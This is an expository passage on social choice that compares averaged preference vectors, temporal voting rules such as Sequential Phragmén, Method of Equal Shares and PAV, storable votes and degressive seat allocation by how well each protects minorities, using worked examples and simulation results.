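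If we draw both vectors as arrows from the same starting point, the tip of the average lies 30% of the way along the straight line from the majority's tip to the minority's. Measured from the starting point, a stretch near the end of that line covers a smaller angle than an equal stretch near the middle, because the end is farther away and more slanted. The first 30% of the line therefore covers less than 30% of the angle, so the average turns less than 30% of the way toward the minority's direction. As the camps move apart, the middle of the line gets closer to the starting point, and the average turns an even smaller share of the way.

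Small minorities lose the most relative to their size. At 150°, a minority of 10% wins 2.3% of contested cases, less than a quarter of its share of the population. A minority of 40% wins 25.5%, nearly two thirds of its share.

Someone who counts all cases could easily miss the problem. The 30% minority gets its way in 63% of all cases at 90° and 47% at 120°, and falls below 30% only when the angle exceeds about 146°. In simulations with two groups, Baharav and colleagues likewise found that both groups got their way in more than their share of all comparisons at angles up to 90°, with all five methods they used.

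Replacing the mean with a median does not help the minority. If everyone in the majority has the same vector, the median of each weight, taken separately, is the majority's value. Feffer and colleagues note that the majority then wins every contested case, whatever the angle between the two groups' vectors.

### A defence of averaging

Averaging is easier to justify than these figures suggest, because it gives the minority the cases that matter much more to it than to the majority. It scores each option at 0.7 times the majority's score plus 0.3 times the minority's. When the two groups disagree, the minority's choice wins if the gap between the two options is more than 7/3 times as large in the minority's scores as in the majority's.

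Averaging favors the option with the highest total satisfaction, as measured by scores. Baharav and colleagues cite a related argument by Shirali and colleagues, who consider averaging principled when the scores themselves matter and not only the rankings. A minority that wins 21% of contested cases, including those it cares about most, may be better off than one that wins a random 30%.

The defence requires scores that are comparable between people, which is hard to establish from rankings or pairwise choices. Giving every vector length 1 amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Without that step, someone with weights (4, 2) would count twice as much in the average as someone with weights (2, 1), although the two rank all options identically. The defence also doesn't help a minority directly opposed to the majority, because the two camps' score gaps are then the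 same size in every case and the larger camp always wins.

### The worst case

Baharav and colleagues proved a formal version of this last observation in 2026. They score a method by dividing each group's agreement rate by its share of the population and taking the lowest result for any group in any possible population. Averaging scores 0, the lowest possible value, while a method that always gives every group its proportional share of all comparisons scores 1.

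The proof uses the two opposed camps above, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The average has the same direction as the majority's vector, and the minority disagrees with that vector on every pair of options. This holds for any number and distribution of options, so the result doesn't depend on spherical symmetry.

Perfect opposition is rare, but the minority does badly even when opposition is well short of perfect. With symmetric options and an angle of 170°, a 30% minority gets its way in about 10% of all cases and 4% of contested ones. The theorem concerns this way of averaging. Some other fixed scoring rules do better, including the angular mean, which averages angles.

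### How much depends on the assumptions

Real groups are less uniform than those in the model. Feffer and colleagues say that variation within groups doesn't remove the problem, but it can change its size considerably. A camp's influence on the average depends on how closely its members agree, as well as on how many there are. Suppose the two camps' central directions are at right angles, and the majority's members are split evenly between two directions, each 60° from their centre. Their vectors partly cancel, so the majority's average has length 0.5. The majority then contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the overall average instead of 0.7, and a united minority of 30% turns that average by 41° instead of 23°. If the minority is split this way and the majority is united, the minority turns the average by only 12°.

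Assuming truthful reports favors the minority, since Feffer and colleagues find that the minority wins nothing in any stable outcome when both groups report strategically. Real vectors are also estimated from a limited number of choices, so some of the measured disagreement may be error.

The symmetry assumption can distort the results in either direction. Suppose the majority cares only about the first of two features and the minority only about the second. Their vectors are at 90°, and a 30% minority wins 26% of contested cases if options differ equally on both features. The minority's share falls to 9% if options typically differ three times as much on the majority's feature, and rises to 58% if they differ three times as much on the minority's. Designers can cause the same shift unintentionally by recording a feature in different units.

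Baharav and colleagues also tested averaging on the real preference vectors for donated food, donated kidneys and self-driving cars (the Moral Machine data). With all features included, averaging was close to harmless by their standard, which is that each of n voters should agree with the result on at least 1/n of the comparisons. The voter who agreed least with the average still agreed on about 58% of comparisons in the food data, 33% in the kidney data and 81% in the car data. However, 1/n is a very low standard for a single voter. It is only 0.25% in the kidney data, where even the 33% agreement is below the 50% expected if each comparison were decided at random.

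The Moral Machine figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the 137 "voters" are countries. Baharav and colleagues fitted one vector to all the answers from each country, so a country split 70 to 30 counts as a single voter and its internal disagreement doesn't appear in the data.

The results were much worse when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided voters most. For kidney allocation, these were a patient's past alcoholism and criminal record. The worst-off voter then agreed with the average on fewer than one comparison in a thousand, about a third of what that voter was entitled to.

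## Voting rules that share out a series of decisions

An averaged preference vector stays the same even if the minority loses a hundred cases in a row. Other methods hold a vote on every decision and consider who wins the other decisions in the series. Martin Lackner studied this problem in 2020 as "perpetual voting", and some later papers call it "temporal voting".

In the standard version, voters submit an approval ballot in each round, and one option wins the round. Plain approval voting always picks the option with the most approvals, regardless of earlier results. A camp without a majority can therefore win every round if the other voters are split. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes a group of friends who eat out every week. If a third of them always want the same pizza restaurant and the others can't agree on an alternative, they all eat pizza every week,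 even if most of them hate it.

Chandak and colleagues study three rules that spread the wins more evenly. All three come from methods of electing committees, with decisions in place of seats. They could be used in hiring. If 20% of a university department work on the same topic and always vote for candidates in their own field, the department should hire at least one such candidate every five years.

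### Three rules applied to ten voters

Take the majority of seven and the minority of three again, with ten questions on which they always disagree.

Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each voter has an imaginary account that starts empty and fills at the same steady rate. Each decision costs one unit and goes to the first option whose supporters can jointly pay for it. Seven people save up one unit faster than three people, but after each purchase they have to start saving again.

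To apply this idea, the rule records each voter's load, which is the total that voter has paid so far. For every option, it calculates how high the supporters' loads would have to rise to cover the cost, and the option with the lowest level wins:

level = (total load of the paying supporters + 1) / (number of paying supporters)

Supporters whose loads are already above this level take on no more load. In our example everyone in a camp has the same load, so the level for a camp of m voters that has already won w times is (w + 1)/m.

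| Round | Level the majority needs | Level the minority needs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Majority |
| 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.33 | Majority |
| 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.33 | Minority |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Majority |
| 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.67 | Majority |
| 6 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.67 | Minority |
| 7 | 0.71 | 3/3 = 1 | Majority |
| 8 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 1 | Majority |
| 9 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | Tie |

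Whichever camp loses the tie-break in round 9 wins round 10, so the final result is seven decisions to three.

The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1. With n voters and T rounds, each decision costs n/T, so the voters together have exactly enough for all the decisions. The supporters of an option split its price as equally as their budgets allow, and the option whose supporters each pay the least wins the round. In the example, with 10 voters and 10 rounds, the price is 1. A decision costs each of the seven majority voters 1/7, or each of the three minority voters 1/3, so the majority wins the first seven rounds. The majority then has no money left, and the minority wins the last three.

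Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which goes back to an 1895 proposal by Thorvald Thiele, chooses the outcomes of all the decisions together. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first decision that goes their way, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule selects the series of outcomes with the most points.

| Majority wins | Minority wins | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 23.40 |
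| 7 | 3 | 23.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 23.53 |
| 10 | 0 | 20.50 |

An eighth win for the majority would add 7 × 1/8 = 0.875 points, but the minority would lose its third win, which is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 point. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows roughly like a logarithm, so PAV divides the decisions in nearly the same way as the Nash product, except that each side wins a whole number of them.

The three rules produce the same totals but differ in how they order the decisions. The minority wins its first decision in round 3 under Phragmén and in round 8 under Equal Shares. If voting stopped after seven rounds, the minority would have won two decisions under Phragmén and none under Equal Shares. Under PAV, the decisions can come in any order.

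### What each rule guarantees

Outside such examples, groups overlap, and nobody may know in advance which ones need protection. Chandak and colleagues therefore use guarantees that cover every possible group of voters. They say that a group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common.

Suppose a group S agrees in k rounds and has at least ℓ × n/k members, for some whole number ℓ. Two guarantees promise it different things:

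- Proportional justified representation (PJR) promises at least ℓ decisions that at least one member of S approves. It doesn't have to be the same member each time.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) promises that at least one member of S approves at least ℓ decisions.

Weak PJR and Weak EJR give these guarantees only to groups that agree in every round (k = T). A group with share α of the voters that agrees in a fraction β of the rounds is guaranteed α × β × T decisions, rounded down. The minority of three always agrees, so it is guaranteed 0.3 × 1 × 10 = 3 decisions.

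Chandak and colleagues illustrate the definitions with four voters and eight rounds. The table lists the options each voter approves:

| | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half of the population and agree on option a in every round, so even Weak PJR guarantees them 0.5 × 8 = 4 decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in only six of the eight rounds. PJR guarantees them 0.5 × 0.75 × 8 = 3 decisions, but Weak PJR guarantees them nothing as a pair.

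The series b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f satisfies PJR. Voters 1 and 2 get their four decisions between them, but voter 1 approves only the first two and voter 2 only the next two. The series fails EJR, which requires at least one of them to approve at least four decisions. The series d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a satisfies EJR, and every voter approves four of its decisions.

EJR makes its guarantee to only one member of a group, but it also applies to smaller groups within that group. If six of ten voters agree in all of ten rounds, one of them must approve at least six decisions. The remaining five voters also agree in every round, so one of them must approve at least five, and so on down to one. The six voters could therefore approve 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 decisions, an average of 3.5, without breaking the guarantee. Such unequal results can't occur in a camp whose members all submit the same ballot,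 because they all approve the same decisions.

The rules differ in what they guarantee and in what they need to know:

| Rule | Information needed beforehand | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | None (online) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of rounds (semi-online) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All options and ballots (offline) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

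The ten-voter example shows why Phragmén satisfies PJR. Suppose the three minority voters won only two of the ten decisions. Their total load would be 2, so they could always have won a third decision by raising their loads to an average of (2 + 1)/3 = 1. Any option that beat theirs must therefore have left its supporters with loads of 1 or less, so the seven other voters' loads total at most 7. But the eight decisions the minority lost added a total load of 8, which is a contradiction, so the minority must have won at least three. Chandak and colleagues' proof extends this argument to groups that agree in only some rounds.

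Phragmén fails Weak EJR when voters approve several options. In Chandak and colleagues' counterexample, ten voters submit the same ballots in each of ten rounds. Three approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. Phragmén alternates between a and b. Six voters approve c in every round, so Weak EJR requires that at least one of them approve six or more of the decisions, but each approves exactly five. The three voters who approve both a and b approve all ten decisions.

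Phragmén and Equal Shares share out the power to make decisions, while PAV shares out satisfaction with the results. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) treats these as two kinds of proportionality, neither of which fully includes the other. Someone who thinks a minority deserves influence in proportion to its size may therefore prefer Phragmén even though PAV satisfies more of the guarantees above.

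Finding the best series under PAV can also take impractically long, but Chandak and colleagues prove that a simpler search finds a series that satisfies EJR. The search starts from any series and changes one decision at a time until no change would add at least n/T² points.

Chandak and colleagues report a proof by Elkind and colleagues that no online or semi-online rule, which must decide without knowing future ballots, can satisfy EJR. Whether an online rule can satisfy Weak EJR was still an open question in March 2026, according to Borodin and Lueger. With full information, rules can meet stronger guarantees. Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, define two, EJR+ and FJR, and prove that for each one, a series of decisions that satisfies it always exists.

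### Where a minority can still lose out

Because the guarantees round down, a 5% minority is guaranteed nothing until the twentieth decision. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, points out that a single voter is guaranteed nothing when there are fewer rounds than voters. No rule could fix this, because if every voter wants something different, each round can satisfy only one of them.

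A minority also loses if its members want different things. Suppose six of ten voters always agree, and each of the other four wants an option that nobody else likes. Under Phragmén, the six need a level of only 5/6 for their fifth win, while a lone voter needs 1 for a first win, so the six win the first five rounds. If the other four were united, they would win two of those five. When each voter approves one fixed option, as in this example, *Perpetual Voting* (2021) shows that Phragmén gives the same results as the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. D'Hondt never gives a party less than its proportional share rounded down, but it can give a large party considerably more when the others are small. Over ten rounds, the result in our example is proportional, with six decisions for the majority and one for each lone voter.

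The rules differ most when a group agrees in only some rounds. Chandak and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and ten rounds. Seventy voters always agree. The other thirty agree in the first seven rounds, but in the last three each wants something different. PJR guarantees the thirty two decisions (0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1, rounded down).

| Rule | Decisions won by the group of thirty |
|---|---|
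| Approval voting | 0 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 2 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 3 |

Equal Shares lets the seventy spend their whole budget on the first seven rounds. The thirty still have all their money, but they split in the last three rounds, so no option there has enough supporters with money left to pay its price of 10, and the rule stops early. Most ways of completing the series give these rounds to the seventy as well. PAV takes this split into account and gives the thirty their three decisions in earlier rounds, where they still agree. Chandak and colleagues prove that Equal Shares satisfies PJR whenever it doesn't stop early.

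A rule that decides each round without knowing voters' later preferences can also miss an outcome that would help some voters and hurt none. In an example by Chandak and colleagues, five of seven voters want the same thing in all seven rounds. The other two agree with each other in the first two rounds and with nobody afterwards. Phragmén and Equal Shares give the first five rounds to the majority and one of the last two to each minority voter. If the minority had won the first two rounds instead, each of its voters would have had two wins, and the majority would still have had five.

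Chandak and colleagues prove that it is sometimes impossible to give every group that agrees only occasionally its full share. In their construction, a very large number of overlapping groups agree in the first few rounds, too many to satisfy at once, and afterwards nobody agrees with anyone. Even slightly lowering the group size that PJR requires creates guarantees that no series of decisions can meet.

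Uncontested decisions can also deprive a minority of its share. Suppose the seven and the three face twenty questions and agree on every second one. Under Phragmén, the majority wins the first contested question and the load of each of its members rises to 1/7. Everyone supports the next decision, and the minority takes on more of the new load because it carried less before, which brings all ten voters to 0.2. With loads equal again, the majority wins the next contested question too, and eventually all ten. PAV gives the same result. The minority approves half of all the decisions, which is more than its 30% share, so every guarantee holds. If the ten uncontested questions all came first, Phragmén would divide the contested ones seven to three.

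These rules also assume that the decisions don't depend on one another. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, considers combining several language models by letting them vote on each piece of a text. A model told to use as many emojis as possible may lose hundreds of votes in a row, then stop supporting emojis because they would no longer fit the text, and so never use the influence it has built up. A model with little weight can also lose the vote mid-sentence, leaving its point unfinished.

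### Decisions of unequal importance

All three rules count every win equally, however much the decision matters to the voters. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance or letting voters report how much they value each option, because some issues may matter more to certain minorities. Someone would then have to find out how important each issue is, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate.

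The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a rule that discourages voters from exaggerating how strongly they feel about a question. Each voter receives a stock of votes and can use several on one question, which leaves fewer for the others. The side with the most votes wins the question.

Suppose each of the ten voters has ten votes to spend across the ten questions. If the seven members of the majority each spend one vote per question, the minority faces seven opposing votes each time. The minority's three members have thirty votes between them, so they can put ten on each of the three questions they care about most and win those. The minority shows its priorities by giving up the other seven questions, so nobody has to judge whose interests are at stake, as someone would under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted votes.

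However, storable votes don't guarantee a proportional share. The majority has 70 votes. If it guessed which three questions the minority had chosen, it could win them all by putting 11 votes on each. It would still have 37 votes for the other seven questions, and the minority would have none left. The minority's best chance is on questions that matter a lot to it and little to the majority.

Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman tested this in laboratory experiments, described in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008). The minority won about as often as the theory predicted, and each side's gains were also close to the predictions. Compared with majority voting, the two groups' combined gains fell only slightly and sometimes rose, because the minority tended to win when the majority had little to lose. A minority that cares equally about every question has less to gain from storable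 votes, and Phragmén or PAV would protect it better.

### What proportional rules cost in simulations

Proportional rules can greatly reduce the total number of wins. Teh compares the highest possible total with the highest total that satisfies a proportionality guarantee. Suppose there are 100 rounds and 100 voters, ten of whom want the same option while the other ninety each want something different. If the ten win every round, there are 1,000 individual wins. PJR requires one decision for each of the ninety, which leaves ten rounds for the ten voters who agree, so the total falls to 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. Teh proves that in the worst case the ratio between the two totals grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of voters, even when there are about as many rounds as voters.

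A weaker guarantee, justified representation (JR), entitles a large enough group to only one decision, so the resulting loss almost disappears in a long series. With 1,000 rounds in this example, JR lowers the total by about 8%, while PJR still lowers it by 81%.

The cost was much lower in Chandak and colleagues' simulations. They placed voters and options as points in a square and had voters approve the nearest option and any others up to 1.5 times as far away. The voters stayed in place for 50 rounds, with 20 new options each round. In one population, six voters formed one cluster and fourteen another. Another had four clusters, three with 20% of the voters each and one with 40%. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials:

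| Rule | Average satisfaction, two clusters | 25th percentile | Gini | Average satisfaction, four clusters | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
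| Round robin | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With two clusters of voters, PAV cut average satisfaction by about a tenth compared with approval voting, but the voter at the 25th percentile approved of a quarter of the decisions instead of almost none, and the Gini coefficient halved. Approval voting produced the most inequality with four clusters, where the largest group had only 40% of the voters but its opponents were divided.

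Under round robin, voters take turns choosing an option they approve. The outcomes were about as equal as under the proportional rules, but voters were much less satisfied, because a voter who decides alone often misses an option that others would also have liked.

The benefits were smaller in two other populations. When 80% of voters were in one tight cluster and 20% in another, PAV lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.17 and average satisfaction from 0.71 to 0.63. When the clusters were close together and held 60% and 40% of voters, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.27 to 0.19, and average satisfaction fell only from 0.54 to 0.52. The general pattern also held with 50 voters and 40 options, and in a replay of real US ballots.

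Chandak and colleagues also tested two of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, which satisfy none of the four guarantees. With two clusters, these rules had Gini coefficients of 0.20 and 0.19, as low as those of the rules with guarantees, and in the population with nearby clusters their outcomes were more equal than PAV's. So in ordinary populations, taking account of past wins seems to matter more than the exact guarantee. The guarantees protect groups in unusual cases, such as that of the thirty voters who agreed only at first.

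### Letting countries vote in the Moral Machine

Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. Individual visitors had answered too few questions to model their preferences accurately, so the researchers fitted one model for each of 197 countries and treated each model as a voter. For comparison, they trained a single pooled model on 100 answers from each country, which chose the option it scored highest.

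The countries mostly agreed on randomly selected options, and every method except round robin performed about equally well. The researchers therefore selected, from 240,000 options, the 500 that the countries ranked most differently. Each of 100 rounds offered 100 of these options, and each country model approved its favourite.

The pooled model chose the same option as approval voting in 87% of rounds, averaged over 1,000 trials (84% in an earlier version of the paper). It agreed less often with the proportional rules, from 61% of rounds for Perpetual Consensus to 76% for PAV. Although it was trained on equal numbers of answers from every country, the model mostly favoured whatever the largest number of countries preferred rather than blending their views in proportion. Averaged preference vectors favour the larger camp in much the same way.

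The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that proportional rules would make the results fairer:

| Method | Gini coefficient | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Approval voting | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The proportional rules' Gini coefficients were only 0.01 or 0.02 lower, though Chandak and colleagues describe them as "much smaller". Satisfaction at the 25th percentile rose by one to three percentage points, while average satisfaction fell by seven to nine. The improvement was far greater in the simulations, where the voters formed separate clusters. Choosing options that countries disagree on doesn't necessarily create opposed camps, because different countries may be in the minority each time.

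The design further limits the results because it gives every country one vote regardless of population and, as in Baharav and colleagues' test, leaves out disagreement within countries. It also uses only the most divisive 0.2% of the available options, so the results give little indication of how often the choice of rule would matter in practice.

Chandak and colleagues call this a small experiment and a possible starting point for further research. They chose the Moral Machine because it allows comparison with earlier work, and they don't consider the ethics of self-driving cars a promising use for their rules. They write that before anyone automated such decisions, people would need to be confident that the models account for all relevant considerations and that automating the decisions is a good idea at all.

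## Electing a committee that then decides by majority

Phragmén and Thiele designed their rules to fill seats in a parliament, whose members then vote on the questions themselves. A proportional share of the seats does not guarantee a proportional share of the decisions. Suppose a population split 70/30 elects a council of 100 members by a perfectly proportional rule, and all members vote with their camp. The majority wins every contested vote by 70 to 30. The minority has its proportional share of seats, but its agreement rate in contested cases is zero, just as it would be if the whole population voted on each question. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) makes the same point about a united group of 51%, which gets more than its fair share from any assembly that decides by simple majority.

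The value of the minority's 30 seats depends on how the council decides. The minority wins about 30% of contested cases if a randomly chosen member settles each question, or if the council uses Phragmén's rule for its own decisions. If the council must be unanimous, a single seat is enough to block any decision.

Majority voting still has an advantage in total satisfaction. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, simulated 500 voters spread evenly along a line and found that committees satisfied them more on average by voting than by letting a random member decide. In one of his examples, however, six voters each care about a single issue. The best three-member committee satisfies two of them by majority vote, while a well-chosen committee satisfies 2⅔ on average if a random member decides.

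### When the smallest camp decides

Now suppose the council has three camps with 45, 45 and 10 seats, each voting as a bloc. Any two camps together have a majority, so the camp of ten decides every yes-or-no question on which the large camps disagree. If they disagree on every question, the smallest camp always gets its way, and each large camp gets its way on half of them if the smallest sides with both equally often.

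Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives a similar example with vote shares of 48%, 37% and 15%. Each camp needs one ally to win, so all three have equal power despite their different sizes. A camp loses only when both of the others oppose it. If every camp is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, this happens a quarter of the time, so each camp is on the winning side in 75% of decisions.

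A small change in seats can end the smallest camp's power. With 51, 39 and 10 seats, the largest camp wins alone and the smallest never affects a result. Even when no camp has a majority, the smallest loses whenever the two larger ones vote together against it.

When there are more than two options, a camp's position matters too. Suppose the large camps want tax rates of 20% and 40%, and the small camp wants 30%. The 30% rate beats either alternative by 55 to 45, because each large camp prefers it to the other's rate. But if the large camps want 20% and 30% and the small camp wants 40%, the 30% rate still wins and the small camp never gets its first choice.

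Small parties in real parliaments don't gain everything that this arithmetic suggests. According to *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, coalition parties mostly receive cabinet posts in proportion to the seats they contribute, with a bonus for small parties. A party with 10 seats that joins one with 45 would get about 18% of the posts before any bonus. Its influence on policy may be larger. *Coalition policy in multiparty governments* compares the policy positions of parties and governments and rejects the idea that partners' influence is proportional to their seats. The results fit equal influence better.

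The order of negotiations may explain part of the difference. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* reports an experiment in which payoffs were close to proportional when participants could commit to a coalition before agreeing how to divide the gains. Otherwise, payoffs depended on who was needed for a majority.

Either way, the remaining camp of 45 is left out. If the coalition lasts and its members always vote together, 45% of the population loses every contested vote.

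### Giving small groups extra seats

One response is to give small groups more seats than their share of the population would give them. Under degressive proportionality, a smaller group gets more seats per person than a larger one, but never more seats in total. The European Parliament defined the principle this way for its member states (*European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, 2011). The "Cambridge Compromise" gives each state five seats plus a number proportional to its population. The scientist Lionel Penrose proposed another version in 1946, which makes seats proportional to the square root of a group's size.

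Extra seats of this kind don't let the smaller of two disciplined camps win a contested vote. Under the square-root rule, a population split 70/30 gets a council split roughly 60/40, and the larger camp still wins every such vote. The smaller camp can never have more seats than the larger, so it can at best tie.

The principle can help when there are several small groups. Suppose one group has 60% of the population and four others have 10% each. With proportional seats, the largest group decides everything. With square-root seats it has 38% and needs one ally, so it loses if all four small groups oppose it. If every group is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, this happens once in 16 votes:

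| | Proportional seats | Square-root seats |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group's share of seats | 60% | 38% |
| Votes the largest group wins | 100% | 94% |
| Votes each small group wins | 50% | 56% |
| Average over the whole population | 80% | 79% |

The average falls slightly, so someone who wants to maximize total satisfaction should prefer proportional seats. The Nash product is higher with square-root seats. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) prove a general version of this result. If every win is worth the same, proportional voting weights are best. If each further win is worth less to people who already win often, the best weights are degressive. If only the worst-off group matters, all groups should have equal weight.

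Their proof assumes that different groups' opinions are independent, and they warn that the result would not hold if those opinions were correlated. A bipolar split is an extreme case of correlation. If the four small groups in the example always vote together against the largest, allocating seats by square root lets 40% of the population win every contested decision against the other 60%.

Degressive seat allocation can also hurt a minority that is larger than the groups around it. Suppose a united 30% faces seven groups of 10% that usually vote together. The square-root rule cuts the minority's seats from 30% to about 20%, because it gives each of the seven smaller groups more than its proportional share. The minority would get more seats if the rule treated the seven as one camp, or if it could register as several groups.

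### Seats for a minority in the centre

So far, the groups have been known in advance, but when voters choose individual candidates, the voting rule determines how many seats each group gets. Faliszewski, Laslier and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Representation of Minorities Under Multiwinner Voting Rules*, tested this on a simulated electorate with two large camps and a small one between them.

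They placed voters on a two-dimensional political map, with 100 clustered on the left, 50 in the centre and 100 on the right. The centre therefore had 20% of the voters. Voters ranked candidates by distance, nearest first. In the first version, 600 candidates were spread evenly over the map, including the empty space between camps. In the second, 500 voters chose from 250 candidates who were distributed like the voters. The researchers then counted how many of the winners were closest to the centre group:

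| Rule | How it works | Centre's seats, candidates spread evenly | Centre's seats, candidates distributed like voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc voting | Each voter supports as many candidates as there are seats | None | Too few |
| k-Borda | Candidates score by how many rivals each voter ranks below them | Nearly all | Too many |
| Single non-transferable vote | Each voter supports one candidate | More than 20% | Close to 20% |
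| Chamberlin–Courant | The committee is chosen so that voters rank their favourite member as highly as possible | More than 20% | Close to 20% |
| Single transferable vote | Votes pass to voters' next choices when candidates win or drop out | About 20% | Close to 20% |
| Greedy Monroe | Each member represents an equal number of voters | About 20%, with less variation | Close to 20% |
| Random districts, most first choices wins | Each random group of voters elects one member | Well below 20% | Above 20% in large committees |

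Bloc voting over-represents the large camps, while k-Borda over-represents the centre. Under bloc voting, a candidate in a large camp can collect 100 votes and a candidate in the centre only about 50, so the large camps fill every seat. Borda scores reward candidates whom nobody ranks very low. In a simplified version, candidates are spread evenly along a line from −3 to 3, and the three camps sit at −2, 0 and 2. Each large camp ranks a candidate at 0 above half of the rivals, and the centre ranks that candidate above all of them, which averages 60% across all voters. A candidate at −2 ranks above all rivals for one large camp, but above only a sixth for the opposite camp and a third for the centre, which averages 53%.

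Every rule became more proportional when the candidates were distributed like the voters. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer candidates in the empty areas to draw votes away. With random districts, the centre went from winning too few seats to winning too many. These districts were tiny, with seven or eight voters each for a 34-seat committee in the first version, so they are weak evidence about real constituencies.

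The experiment isolates the effect of the voting rule, because the same voters and candidates can produce a committee with no centrists or one made up almost entirely of them, depending on the rule. It can't show how often these results occur in real elections, since the researchers chose the positions of the voters and candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to a minority outside the centre. A minority at the edge of the map would not have the advantage that k-Borda gives to compromise candidates.

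They also measured seats, not decisions. A proportional 34-seat committee would have about seven centrists and 13 or 14 members from each large camp. If the large camps always disagreed, the seven centrists would decide every vote, so the rules that gave the centre a proportional share of seats would have given it far more than its share of power.

### From seats to satisfaction

In *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality*, Jaworski and Skowron (2022) studied the committee's decisions as well as its election. They placed 200 voters and 150 candidates on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Each voter approved every candidate within 0.2 of their own position, and the voters elected a committee of 25.

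The researchers compared three versions of Phragmén's rule, in which voters save up virtual money to buy seats. The linear version is the ordinary rule. The degressive version halves a voter's income each time a candidate they approve wins a seat, so groups that already have several seats win more of them slowly. The regressive version favours large groups by making popular candidates cheaper. A candidate with 40% support costs about an eighth as much as a candidate with 20%. Jaworski and Skowron suggest regressive rules for tasks such as awarding research grants, where each field should get some funding but widely supported projects should come first.

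The committee then voted by majority on 100 issues, also placed on the line. A centre-left voter, for example, always supported moderate left-wing proposals, was less likely to support radical ones, and was even less likely to support right-wing ones.

The positions came from four beta distributions, a family of curves that can pile people up in the middle, at one end or at both ends. The table shows roughly what percentage of voters each curve puts in the left, middle and right thirds of the line, followed by average satisfaction with the committee's decisions over 1,000 simulations:

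| Population | Left / middle / right | Degressive | Linear | Regressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in the middle | 26 / 48 / 26 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| Peak left of the middle | 54 / 42 / 5 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| Crowded at the left end | 77 / 18 / 5 | 0.555 | 0.659 | 0.651 |
| Crowded at both ends | 39 / 22 / 39 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.584 |

The population concentrated at both ends closely resembles the one with two large camps and a small centre. Its centrists had fewer representatives than voters at the ends but were more satisfied with the decisions. Neither end has a majority in a proportional committee, so the centre is in the same position as the camp with 10 seats out of 100. In the lopsided populations, the degressive rule favoured voters in the thinly populated areas more than the other rules did. When most voters were in the middle, satisfaction with decisions tended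 to rise with the number of representatives.

The linear rule had the highest average in all four populations, but Jaworski and Skowron don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a proportional committee is a small copy of the population, so its majority usually agrees with the majority of voters, and following the majority satisfies the most people. This would also explain the degressive rule's poor result in the population crowded at the left end, where the extra seats for the other 23% of voters can let them outvote the 77% on the left.

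However, most of the linear rule's leads are too small to matter. In the population with two crowded ends, it beat the degressive rule by only 0.001, and the degressive rule came out ahead when voters approved candidates up to 0.5 away. With that wider range, the regressive rule did best in the other three populations.

Under the regressive rule, satisfaction along the line followed the distribution of voters most closely, so voters were more satisfied where there were more of them. Jaworski and Skowron see this as an argument against degressive proportionality, but it is a doubtful standard of fairness, because it rewards people for having many neighbours who agree with them. When voters were crowded at two ends, the regressive rule also had the lowest average satisfaction, and the standard deviation of satisfaction between voters was 0.28, compared with about 0.15 under the other rules.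 This is probably because the rule turns a small chance advantage at one end into a majority of seats, so the other end loses most disputes.

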